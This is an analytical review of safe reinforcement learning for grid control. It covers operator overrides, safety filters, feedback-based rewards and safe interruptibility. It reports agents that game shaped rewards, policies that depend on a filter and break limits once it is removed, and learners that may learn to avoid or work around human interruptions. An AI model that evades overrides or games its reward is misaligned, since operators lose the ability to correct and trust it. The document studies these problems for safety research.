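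The safe-action record accurately shows what happened but omits the rejected command. It also stores an action that the policy did not choose. *CommonPower* (2024), which presents a software framework for smart-grid control, warns that this can cause problems for on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place, using five algorithms and ten training runs for each. A program overrode unsafe actions, replacing them with a random safe action in one set of runs and with the nearest safe action in another. The penalty record gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides in both. The safe-action record and the combined record helped when the substitute was the nearest safe action but made learning worse when it was random, probably because a random safe action is a poor example to learn from. An operator's correction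 should be a better example, but operators may sometimes also choose an action that is safe but otherwise poor.

Some methods therefore do not assume that the person's correction was good. RLIF, a robotics method described in *UniIntervene++*, instead treats the moment a person takes over as a negative reward.

### One override on the feeder, step by step

Akter and Nazaripouya's voltage controller stores both actions and adds much more. They call the algorithm HI-LSAC (Human-Interactive Lagrangian Soft Actor-Critic). The following example shows a single step with made-up numbers.

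It is early evening, and the policy proposes to leave a capacitor off and a battery idle. Before any command reaches the network, a power-flow simulation calculates the voltages that would result. The feeder carries three-phase power, so there is a voltage for each phase at each node. One of them comes out at 0.938 times nominal, below the limit of 0.95. A single reading outside the band is enough to trigger a correction, and its target is the distance to the nearest limit:

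$$\Delta V = 0.95-0.938 = 0.012 .$$

The module tries the capacitor first. It simulates the step with the capacitor off and then on, and keeps the setting that leaves the smaller violation. Switching the capacitor on raises the voltage to 0.944 and reduces $\Delta V$ to 0.006.

Next comes the battery's reactive power. To measure how strongly it affects this voltage, the module simulates slightly more and slightly less of it. With 10 kvar more (a kvar is a unit of reactive power) the voltage is 0.9445, and with 10 kvar less it is 0.9435. The sensitivity $S$ is therefore 0.001 / 20 = 0.00005 per kvar, and the new command is

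$$Q_{\text{new}}=\Pi\Big[Q_{\text{old}}+\frac{\Delta V}{S}\Big]=\Pi\Big[0+\frac{0.006}{0.00005}\Big]=\Pi[120],$$

where $\Pi$ cuts the result back to what the battery can deliver. If the maximum is 80 kvar, the voltage reaches 0.948.

The module closes the remaining gap of 0.002 with active power, using the same calculation. At a sensitivity of 0.00004 per kilowatt, the battery has to deliver 50 kW, which brings the voltage to 0.950, inside the band. If that had not been enough, the module would have tried devices elsewhere on the feeder. The module repeats the sequence until the simulation predicts no violations or it reaches a maximum number of rounds, so a corrected action can still break a limit.

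The corrected action goes to the network. The algorithm then stores one transition in the replay buffer with the corrected action and what followed, and another with the rejected action and what the simulation predicted would have followed. The policy can therefore learn from the predicted outcome of a blocked command, which no log of real operations could provide, but only because a model of the network is available.

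The rejected action needs a reward, and the simulated one may be misleading. Say the proposal would have earned $r^{\pi}=-0.9$, while the correction earned only $r^{\text{H}}=-1.3$ because it switched a capacitor and drained the battery. Judged by operating reward alone, the unsafe action was better. Akter and Nazaripouya therefore assign

$$r^{\text{rej}}=\min\big\{\,r^{\pi}-\kappa_{\text{H}}-\kappa_{\text{sev}}\,c,\;\; r^{\text{H}}-\Delta_r\,\big\}.$$

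Here $c$ is the total size of the predicted violations, $\kappa_{\text{H}}$ is a fixed penalty for needing a correction, $\kappa_{\text{sev}}$ sets how much severity counts, and $\Delta_r$ is the minimum gap between the two rewards. With $c=0.012$, $\kappa_{\text{H}}=0.1$, $\kappa_{\text{sev}}=10$ and $\Delta_r=0.2$, the first expression is −0.9 − 0.1 − 0.12 = −1.12. This is higher than the correction's reward of −1.3, so the penalties alone would have left the unsafe action with the better reward. The rejected action instead gets the lower second value, −1.5, and its reward is always at least $\Delta_r$ below that of the correction.

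The gap applies only to the immediate reward. The algorithm ranks actions by $Q$, which also includes later rewards, and the correction has left the battery with less charge for the rest of the evening. Suppose future rewards are worth −20.0 after the rejected action and −20.5 after the corrected one. With $\gamma=0.95$, the rejected action has a total of −1.5 − 19.0 = −20.5 and the corrected one −1.3 − 19.5 = −20.8, so the algorithm again ranks the unsafe action higher. The Lagrangian penalty lowers the unsafe action's value, but it isn't guaranteed to be large enough to reverse the ranking.

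For this reason, it helps that HI-LSAC does not rely on rewards alone. Soft actor-critic trains two kinds of neural network: critics, which estimate $Q$, and an actor, which is the policy. The actor normally learns to choose actions that the critics rate highly while keeping some randomness. Akter and Nazaripouya add an imitation term to its loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}=\mathcal{L}_{\pi}^{\text{SAC}}+\omega_{\text{H}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mu(s_t)-a_t^{\text{H}}\rVert^2\big],$$

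where $\mu(s_t)$ is the policy's average command on a scale from −1 to 1, $a_t^{\text{H}}$ is the corrected command, and $\omega_{\text{H}}$ sets the weight of imitation. If 50 kW is half the battery's range, an average command of zero adds 0.25 to the squared distance. A separate store of successful corrections provides a second imitation term whose weight shrinks as training goes on, so the policy copies closely at first and later has more freedom.

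In the quadrotor experiment, storing both the policy's proposed action and its substitute helped when the substitute was the nearest safe action, but it was one of the methods that did badly when the substitute was random. HI-LSAC's corrections are closer to the nearest-safe-action case because they start from the policy's proposal and change it where needed.

A more serious limitation is that the module, HI-LSAC's stand-in for the operator, looks only one interval ahead. It will accept an action that empties the battery at four o'clock if the voltages at five are fine. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, handle a similar problem in a microgrid, a small local network with its own generation and storage. They require the batteries to be able to supply the microgrid for a set time if its outside connections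 fail. They calculate backwards from the end of such an outage to find which charge levels are safe now, and their program replaces any proposed action that would leave this safe range with the nearest one that stays within it. An experienced operator would think ahead in much the same way.

### The test with corrections switched off

Akter and Nazaripouya then tested the trained policy without corrections on the 13-node feeder for 50 simulated days of 24 intervals each. They used the same randomly chosen load profiles for every method. The policies still chose actions with some randomness, which makes the test harder than if each policy took its average action.

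The comparison included PPO, plain SAC, SAC with the Lagrangian penalty, and an earlier method with rule-based corrections from *Optimal Volt/Var Control for Unbalanced Distribution Networks* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The published percentages are consistent with 38 voltage readings per interval, or 45,600 in all, and the counts in the third column are calculated from that total.

| Method | Violation rate | Readings outside the band | Largest deviation from nominal | Power loss |
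|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 1,288 | 0.075 | 11.0 kW |
| SAC | 0.49% | 222 | 0.058 | 5.0 kW |
| Lagrangian SAC | 0.41% | 185 | 0.061 | 5.4 kW |
| Earlier rule-based correction | 0.36% | 166 | 0.057 | 5.55 kW |
| HI-LSAC | 0% | 0 | 0.049 | 4.4 kW |

This is good evidence that corrections made during training can improve a policy that later acts without them. During training, HI-LSAC had slightly higher power losses than the other two SAC methods, which Akter and Nazaripouya explain as a trade-off for safety. That trade-off did not appear in the test, where HI-LSAC also had the lowest power loss.

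The margin is thin, however. The largest deviation was 0.0489 against a limit of 0.05, a difference of 0.13 volts on a 120-volt supply. The correction rule may be partly responsible, since it targets the nearest limit, so the policy learns many actions that end up just inside the band. A rule with a target slightly further inside the band would be easy to try.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of the method matters. HI-LSAC adds executed corrections, stored rejections, the reward gap and two imitation terms to Lagrangian SAC. It differs from the earlier correction method in the Lagrangian penalty and in the devices it can use. The table gives one figure for each method, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the small difference between 185 and 166 bad readings could easily be due to chance, though the drop from 166 to zero is more convincing.

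Zero violations in 50 days is still compatible with a fair number of bad days. Let $p$ be the true share of days with at least one violation. If the days are independent, the chance of seeing none in 50 is $(1-p)^{50}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058 .$$

At 95% confidence, the test rules out only violation rates above about 6% of days, or some 21 days a year. The 45,600 readings are not independent trials, because voltages at neighbouring nodes and in successive hours rise and fall together. Treating them as independent would make the bound misleadingly low. Getting the bound below 1% of days would take about 300 days without a violation. That many days are easy to simulate, but the result would still apply only to days like the simulated ones.

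### Why violation rates during training look so good

HI-LSAC's violation rate during training drops quickly to almost zero and stays there, while PPO, SAC and Lagrangian SAC continue to break limits occasionally. But HI-LSAC's curve includes the corrected actions, so a policy that learned nothing could still produce a curve near zero. A plot of how often the module corrected an action would show more about the policy.

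A drone experiment shows how much the two measures can differ. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor in a figure of eight. A safety filter simulated where each proposed action would lead and, if the drone would leave its limits, made the smallest change that kept it within them. The algorithm recorded the proposed action and subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to $\alpha$ times the squared size of the correction. The highest possible score was 250.

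| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Violations during training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

Without the filter or any penalty, the drone broke limits in 82.8% of training steps, so the filter made training much safer. The four policies had nearly identical violation rates, but two could barely fly without the filter, while the other two scored just as well without it. When the penalty for corrections is small, the policy relies on the filter to keep the drone within its limits. The penalty weight that gave the highest score with the filter on also produced one of the two policies that could barely fly without it.

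All the policies broke limits once the filter was off, including the two that kept their scores, although those trained with a higher $\alpha$ did so less often. The task made violations more likely because the path extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the reward encouraged the drone to leave it. Safety and reward conflict less often on the feeder, which may partly explain why HI-LSAC passed its test and the drones did not.

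A low violation rate at the end of training can be misleading even without operator overrides. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021) trained a policy to regulate grid frequency using penalties alone. The policy stayed within the limits by the end of training but violated them again in testing.

Dependence on the override is less of a problem if the override is permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a safety filter, without any information about the filter, can still eventually reach the best performance that the safety limits allow, assuming the same filter stays in place afterwards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) follows this approach for line overloads. Its policy learns nothing about limits, and a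 one-step simulation rejects any action that would overload a line. This design makes more sense when the check is a program than when it is a person, because a person cannot watch every action for years.

### Who did the overriding

In HI-LSAC, an algorithm takes the human operator's place. Akter and Nazaripouya designed it to imitate an operator's reasoning, and it tries capacitors first, as operators do. But it computes its corrections with the same power-flow software that simulates the feeder in the experiment, so its model of the network has no errors. On a real feeder, line data are incomplete and the load changes between the calculation and the action, so a correction could miss a violation or cause one.

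Sun and colleagues, whose method is the forerunner of HI-LSAC, also used a program. Their "human intervention module" follows rules based on how sensitive each voltage is to reactive power. During offline training, it changes the reactive power of solar inverters, first to remove local voltage violations and then to even out differences between the three phases. The method already had a switch between the policy's action and the correction, a guidance term in the actor's loss, and a replay buffer with both dangerous and safe transitions. Akter and Nazaripouya use these elements too, and added capacitors, active power from batteries and the Lagrangian penalty. Sun and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a larger standard network, a modified IEEE 123-bus feeder.

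People contributed to both modules by choosing the rules and the order of the corrections, which is closer to a prior that acts during training than to an operator overriding a controller. The results are therefore evidence that a policy can learn from good corrections, but they do not show whether operators would make corrections as good, or have time to.

Saunders and colleagues' formula can be used to estimate how much operator time training would take. If an operator took 20 seconds to check each proposed set of commands and correct it where necessary, a training run of 100,000 steps would need about 556 hours. If a simulation checked every step first and passed on only those with a predicted violation, say 3%, the operator would need about 17 hours. That is feasible for a utility, and the number of cases should fall as the policy improves.

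## Operator judgements turned into reward

Operators can judge a controller's behaviour afterwards, without touching the controls, so judgements are easier to collect than overrides. But the algorithm has to convert each judgement into a numerical reward, and a poor conversion can teach the controller something the operator never meant.

### From a judgement to a number

The most direct judgement is a score. For example, an operator rates a simulated day of battery operation 7 out of 10, and the algorithm adds that score, scaled, to the reward. But two operators may mean different things by 7, and one operator's standard may drift over a long session.

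Comparisons avoid the scale. The operator sees two days and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. Each day $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, and the probability that the operator prefers day $i$ to day $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad\text{where}\quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

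A neural network learns to predict the scores by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all recorded choices. If it scores two days at 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the operator picks the first is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the operator picks the first and 1.31 if not, so a choice with a lower predicted probability changes the scores more. The trained network then supplies the reward.

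The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether either day was acceptable. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), an expert compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar landing. When both landings failed, the expert chose the "better" failure, for example a quick crash that saved fuel over a long hover before an inevitable crash. Such a pair helps the network rank crashes but does not indicate that both are unacceptable.

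One fixed score may also be too simple for an operator whose priorities change. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes a simulated energy-storage task, gives the example of operators who prioritize cost when prices peak and the system's lifespan when it is under stress. An algorithm trained on both kinds of choice without the context will learn an average that suits neither situation.

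Some methods do not learn a score from operator judgements. The controller in Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), *Human-in-the-loop*, makes small random changes to its settings, and the user reports which of two consecutive time steps was better. Wang, Xu and Jones prove that, under mild assumptions, these changes will not make the system unstable, but so far only numerical experiments support the method. Building control, one of the suggested uses, is a sensible place to try it because a slightly worse room temperature does no harm.

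Experts can also write down their judgements for engineers to convert into rewards. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), expert assessors wrote reports on the agents' good and bad behaviour. The developers plan to build reward functions from these reports and test them against further expert feedback. Experts can explain in a report why a manoeuvre was poor, which they cannot do with a thumbs-down, but an engineer may still translate the explanation into a reward incorrectly.

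### Judging safety separately

A single score mixes safety with everything else the operator likes, so a cheap but risky day can score higher than a safe one. Designers can instead collect safety judgements separately and use them for the cost $c_t$ in the constrained form of the problem. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) learns this cost from labels that a person or a program gives to whole runs between rounds of training. Its method, like the one in *TraCeS* (2025), has to infer from each label which step was unsafe.

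Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the judgements drive the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ directly. They had language models in mind, but the method applies to any controller with a limited set of states and actions. Each update of their first algorithm works as follows:

1. For every state and every possible action, a simulator produces two runs. One starts with that action and then follows the policy, while the other follows the policy throughout.
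2. A group of $M$ evaluators compares the two runs twice, once for performance and once for safety.
3. The algorithm converts the share of evaluators who preferred the first run into an estimate of how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual choice. It does this separately for performance ($\hat A_r$) and safety ($\hat A_g$).
4. The policy becomes more likely to choose actions with a high value of $\hat A_r+\lambda\hat A_g$.
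5. The evaluators also see a run by itself and decide whether it was safe. If a share $p$ of them say yes, the estimated safety margin is $\hat h=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\lambda$ changes to $\lambda-\eta\hat h$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The algorithm also keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a fixed maximum.

The safety verdict in the last step sets a zero point, which comparisons alone cannot do. If 48 of 64 evaluators call the run safe, the margin is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and $\lambda$ falls. If only 16 do, the margin is about −1.1 and $\lambda$ rises, which gives safety more weight in the next update.

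This calculation treats disagreement among evaluators as a measure of how safe a run was, which is questionable for a power network. All 64 operators would call a day unsafe whether the voltage was 1.07 or 1.12 times nominal, so the estimate would not distinguish the two. The estimate is also very sensitive near unanimity. With the discount factor and run length that Liu and colleagues used, the formula caps a unanimous "safe" at about 10, and a single dissenter lowers it to 4.1.

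Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the average shortfalls in reward and in safety over $T$ updates. Up to constant factors, the bound is the sum of three errors. The error from limited training falls as $1/\sqrt T$. The error from having only $M$ evaluators is proportional to $L\sqrt{(\log M)/M}$, where $L$ describes how strongly errors in the shares affect the estimates. More training cannot reduce this error, but going from 16 to 256 evaluators cuts it by about two thirds. The error from stopping each run after $H$ steps is proportional to $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. The guarantee covers averages over all the updates, so the final policy may still fall short in reward or safety.

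The test problem had 10 states and 4 actions, which gave 40 pairs of runs. With 64 evaluators and one round of runs per update, every change to the policy required 5,120 comparisons and 64 verdicts. A second algorithm compares the current policy with a slightly altered copy and needs only 192 answers, but it learned much more slowly and its performance dropped more when there were few evaluators. No control room could supply even 192 answers per update for long. The evaluators were programs that chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which the algorithm also assumes when it converts their answers.

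### A language model scores, an expert checks

If operators have too little time to judge thousands of steps, a language model could do most of the judging and refer the doubtful cases to them. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, tried this on optimal power flow, a central task of grid operation in which the controller sets the output and voltage of every generator to meet demand at the lowest cost within the network's limits.

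Their controller learns with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm. Its physical reward, $r_t^{\text{env}}$, subtracts generation cost and penalties for overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits, excessive reactive power and overly fast changes in output. These penalties, weighted by Lagrange multipliers, give the controller a numerical safety signal before any language model is involved.

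The language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, adds a score based on operating requirements stated in words, some of which are hard to write as formulas. Every $K$ training steps, it receives the state, the action and the physical result. Its instructions put safety first and tell it to assess whether the system is safe, then find the worst violation, check whether the controller's response suits it, look at the recent trend, and finally choose a score. That score applies to every step until the next query.

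A review begins when something looks wrong, typically because violations are severe or repeated, scores stay low, or a score doesn't fit the physical outcome. The language model summarizes the recent block of steps for a human expert, who can correct the current score or rewrite the scoring guide. The training reward is then

$$r_t=\beta\,r_t^{\text{env}}+\alpha\,\Phi_t,$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the score after any correction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. To take made-up numbers, let $\beta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and the physical reward be −4.0. If the language model gives a badly overloaded step a mild −0.2, the training reward is −4.1. An expert who changes the score to −0.9 lowers the reward to −4.45.

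Rewriting the guide is a more efficient correction than overriding a single action during training, because it changes all later scores. However, each score is held until the next query, so a good score at one step also rewards the steps that follow, even if one of them overloads a line, and only the physical reward reflects that mistake.

Corrections may also come too late for the steps that prompted them. By the time an expert reviews a block, its steps are already in the replay buffer with their old rewards, and the published algorithm does not update them. The buffer holds 200,000 steps and training lasts only 50,000, so old steps are not overwritten and the algorithm can keep learning from the wrong rewards until training ends. Recalculating the stored rewards after each review would be an easy improvement.

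### Results on two test grids

Tu and colleagues trained three versions of the controller on two standard test networks, one with 30 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect) and one with 118. The violation rate is the share of all line, voltage, reactive-power and ramping limits that the controller breaks in an hourly step. The table gives averages over the test, with the standard deviation of the violation rate in brackets.

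| Training signal | Violations, 30 buses | Cost, 30 buses | Violations, 118 buses | Cost, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical reward only | 7.41% (0.16) | 577 | 9.61% (1.56) | 212,000 |
| With language-model score | 4.26% (0.29) | 555 | 9.33% (1.18) | 142,000 |
| With score and expert review | 2.53% (0.54) | 613 | 8.29% (1.15) | 178,000 |

The finished policies act without the language model or the expert, so these results are evidence of whether the controller itself became safer. On the small grid, it clearly did in this experiment. The language model's score reduced both violations and cost, and expert review then reduced violations further but raised cost by about 10%.

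The results on the larger grid give much weaker support. The language model alone made almost no difference to violations. Expert review lowered the rate by another 1.04 points, slightly less than the standard deviation. If that deviation describes variation among the ten test days, the gain is about twice its standard error, which is borderline even for this one pair of policies. The results for both grids come from a single random seed, so another training run might have changed the order of the methods, though the differences on the small grid are larger.

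Even the best policies broke too many limits for real use. The 30-bus network has roughly 80 of the limits that Tu and colleagues count, so 2.53% means about two broken limits in every hour. On the 118-bus network, which has roughly 400 such limits, the best policy broke more than 30. A conventional optimal-power-flow program requires every solution to meet these limits.

It is also unclear why the score helped. The scoring instructions put safety first, so the score may have worked partly as a heavier penalty for violations, and expert review may have made that penalty heavier still. This is consistent with the lower violations and higher cost that came with expert review. Tu and colleagues could have tested this explanation with a fourth controller that had larger penalty weights and no language model. They introduced the language model to handle requirements that are hard to express in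 numbers, but they measured only cost and numerical limits, so the results don't show whether the controller followed the requirements that existed only in words.

Tu and colleagues refer to "domain experts" without saying how many there were, whether any had worked in a control room, or how often they intervened. Their examples show experts correcting scores that understated severe violations, which an engineer with no operating experience could also do. In the lunar-landing study, the "domain expert" was one of the authors. So Tu's results are some evidence that a person's corrections help, but they are not evidence that an operator's knowledge helps.

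### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a score directly to the reward can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that never does this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

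This is potential-based reward shaping. Over a run, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, and the second, after discounting, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The $\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, as do the later ones, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy starts from the same state, so all their totals change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, can be guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

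When a run ends, nothing cancels the last potential, so every final state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. A small problem in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), which proposes using a language model's scores as potentials, shows why. Two moves forward lead through three states to a reward of 1, worth 0.9 after discounting, and moving back gives a reward of −0.1. Hounwanou and colleagues tried four sets of potentials, some of them far larger than the reward, and the best policy was always to go forward. But if the final state had a potential of −10 and the others zero, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2, while moving back and forth forever would be worth about −0.5, so the best policy would never finish. In a grid simulator, a collapse ends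 the run, so the designer would have to give the collapsed grid a potential of zero, however bad it looks.

Directly added rewards have no such protection. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for simple grid worlds. In one task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting this reward and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. With a potential, walking in a circle would add no reward, because the agent ends where it began.

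Yet direct rewards can also help a great deal. On the same task, the average success rate was 2.3% without added rewards, 58.3% with the language model's first attempt and 97.6% after it revised the reward in response to test runs. In another task, where the agent must avoid lava, the first attempt lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revision raised it only to 54.4%. On the key-and-door task, the first-attempt results had a standard deviation of 47 points over ten seeds, so some runs almost always succeeded and others almost always failed. Given this spread, Tu's single run looks like weaker evidence, although the language model in that study scored steps and did not write the reward function.

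Potential-based shaping limits what operators' judgements can achieve, though it might seem the safer way to use them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect as starting the algorithm with different estimates of $Q$. The operator's judgement therefore influences where the controller explores first, and this influence fades as experience accumulates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that any gain in learning speed depends on the initial estimates and on the task's own reward, so it is not assured.

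If the physical reward leaves out something the operator cares about, no choice of potential will make the best policy account for it. Tu and colleagues wanted to add such requirements, so their score had to be able to change the best policy, which means a wrong score can change it too. The added score reverses the choice between two policies whenever $\alpha$ times the gain in total score exceeds $\beta$ times the loss in total physical reward.

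Designers can reasonably use potentials for hints and constraints for requirements. "The grid is recovering well" is a hint, and a mistake in it only wastes training time. A requirement, such as "Never rely on that transformer in a heatwave", should change the policy. Tu's score could not serve as a potential without changes, because it depends on the action as well as the state. It would also be nearly useless as a potential if held constant between queries, since $\gamma\Phi-\Phi$ would then be close to zero.

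### Volunteered and prompted feedback

The quality of a judgement may depend on when someone gives it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this in a virtual-reality workshop. Participants sorted crates while a robot made deliveries around them, and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it had kept a sufficient distance from others. One group of 23 could open the rating prompt whenever they liked, while the other 21 saw it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

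The prompted group gave more feedback than the group that volunteered it, 9.2 responses per person against 5.2, without reporting a credibly higher mental workload. But 93% of the prompted responses were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. Afterwards, all participants rated how safe they had felt. These ratings had almost no relation to feedback in the prompted group, but in the other group each one-unit rise on the normalized safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. This difference between the groups is credible but imprecise, with a 95% interval running from a slight effect to a very large one.

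The result for physical danger is much less clear. Coroiu and colleagues calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each response, and they interpret the data as a sign that volunteered feedback is more sensitive to safety violations. But the interval for the difference includes zero, and the estimate seems to contradict their interpretation. If a thumbs-up counts as 1, greater danger to the participant made a positive response slightly less likely in the prompted group and slightly more likely in the group that volunteered feedback. The experiment supports the claim that volunteered feedback reflects how safe people feel, but not the claim that it detects dangerous events better than prompted feedback.

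The design may have exaggerated the difference. Prompts appeared just as the robot completed a task, when people may be inclined to approve. The robots also stopped automatically before any collision, so the distance was always literally "sufficient". The participants came from the researchers' own institute. Nobody trained a robot on the participants' feedback, so the effect on a learned policy is unknown.

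The result is hard to transfer to a control room because the participants judged a robot moving near their own bodies, whereas an operator reads voltages and line loadings that a program can already check against limits. Volunteered feedback would be most useful for concerns that no limit captures, such as a switching plan that is permitted but cannot be reversed. But operators have the least time to volunteer feedback when the system is in most trouble, and their silence could mean either that all is well or that they are too busy. The experiment had a version of this problem, since Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people who gave no feedback.

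The finding about prompts is easier to apply. A questionnaire at the end of a quiet shift would have much the same weakness as one after every third crate, because its timing is unrelated to danger. Tu's reviews are better timed, since signs of trouble trigger them, but an expert sees only the blocks that trigger one. If the language model rates a risky plan highly and the plan breaks no limit, no review follows. Letting operators mark a moment with one key and explain it after the shift would cover some of those cases and take little of their attention.

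## How overrides can bias what is learned

An override changes both the command that reaches the network and the data the controller learns from. If operators often override the controller in a certain state, it may learn to avoid that state or to seek it out, even though they never meant the override to be part of the task.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gave this problem its standard form. In its example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. These shutdowns make sorting indoors more rewarding on average, although the original reward was correct and the person only meant to protect the robot.

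### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own behaviour, so that it does not count as an event in the environment. Let $I(s)$ be the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the rule that takes over, and $\theta_t$ a cap between 0 and 1. The learner then acts according to

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

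The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a schedule with $\theta_t$ rising to 1 under which $\pi$ eventually performs as well as the best policy for the task without interruptions. Such a policy learns from interrupted experience but eventually acts as if it will not be interrupted again.

Two classic algorithms differ on this. After each step, both Q-learning and Sarsa move their estimate of $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards a target:

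$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

Q-learning looks ahead to the best next action, whereas Sarsa uses the next action that actually occurred, which may be the operator's.

Suppose a controller can relieve a congested line in two ways. The fast route is a single switching action, worth 10 if the controller continues from the new arrangement. Half the time, the operator reverses the change and the outcome is worth 2. The slow route is a series of smaller changes worth 7. Without discounting, Sarsa values the fast route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the controller learns to prefer the slow route. Q-learning uses the higher of the two outcomes and values the fast route at 10, so the controller still prefers it.

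Sarsa would keep the fast route if the operator stepped in less than 37.5% of the time. If the operator will go on stepping in half the time, Sarsa's choice of the other route is better, because it earns 7 while the fast route earns 6 on average. If the overrides stop after training, Q-learning's choice of the fast route is better, because it earns 10 while Sarsa's still earns 7.

Q-learning gives this answer only if the data show the operator's action as the action taken. The naive record described earlier stores the controller's command instead. With that record, "carry on" would lead to 10 and 2 equally often, so its value would fall to 6 and Q-learning would drop the fast route too.

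Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also repair Sarsa with a small change. When the repaired version looks ahead, it uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action that was taken. It still learns on-policy, so the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't determine whether overrides bias what an algorithm learns. According to Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, this depends on the quantity the algorithm optimises. A method that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward takes overrides fully into account, so it may learn ways around them.

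By this reasoning, soft actor-critic resembles Q-learning, because its critics estimate future value using a next action drawn from the policy. PPO learns from what actually happened next, including the operator's actions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include PPO, are easy to make safely interruptible.

### What the guarantee requires

The proofs assume a finite problem with bounded rewards, in which every state is reachable from every other, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often and gradually stop choosing at random. The proofs assume a separate stored value for each state and action, so their results can guide work with neural networks but aren't guaranteed to hold there.

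The learner's need to try every action conflicts with safety. If the operator always steps in, the learner never finds out what its own action would have done. Orseau and Armstrong therefore cap the probability of interruption at $\theta_t$ even after someone has pressed the button, so the system must sometimes ignore the operator. Under one schedule that they prove sufficient, $\theta_t=1-1/\log t$, it would ignore about 7% of overrides after a million steps. Another schedule ignores 1% in a state that the learner has visited 10,000 times. Either is acceptable in a simulator, but no grid operator would accept a live controller that ignores overrides at random.

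"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves scheduled interruptions, such as an operator taking over at 2 a.m. every day, for future work. A controller should prepare for these as it should for planned maintenance, but a policy that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no incentive to do so.

### When a controller should learn from an override

The warehouse example assumes that the reward is correct and that the interruption is irrelevant to the task. In critical infrastructure, an override often means that something is wrong. If training keeps overrides from affecting what the controller learns, the controller does not learn from these warnings. If it loses reward for every override, it learns to avoid whatever prompts one, whether that is real danger, the operator's caution or the operator's mistake.

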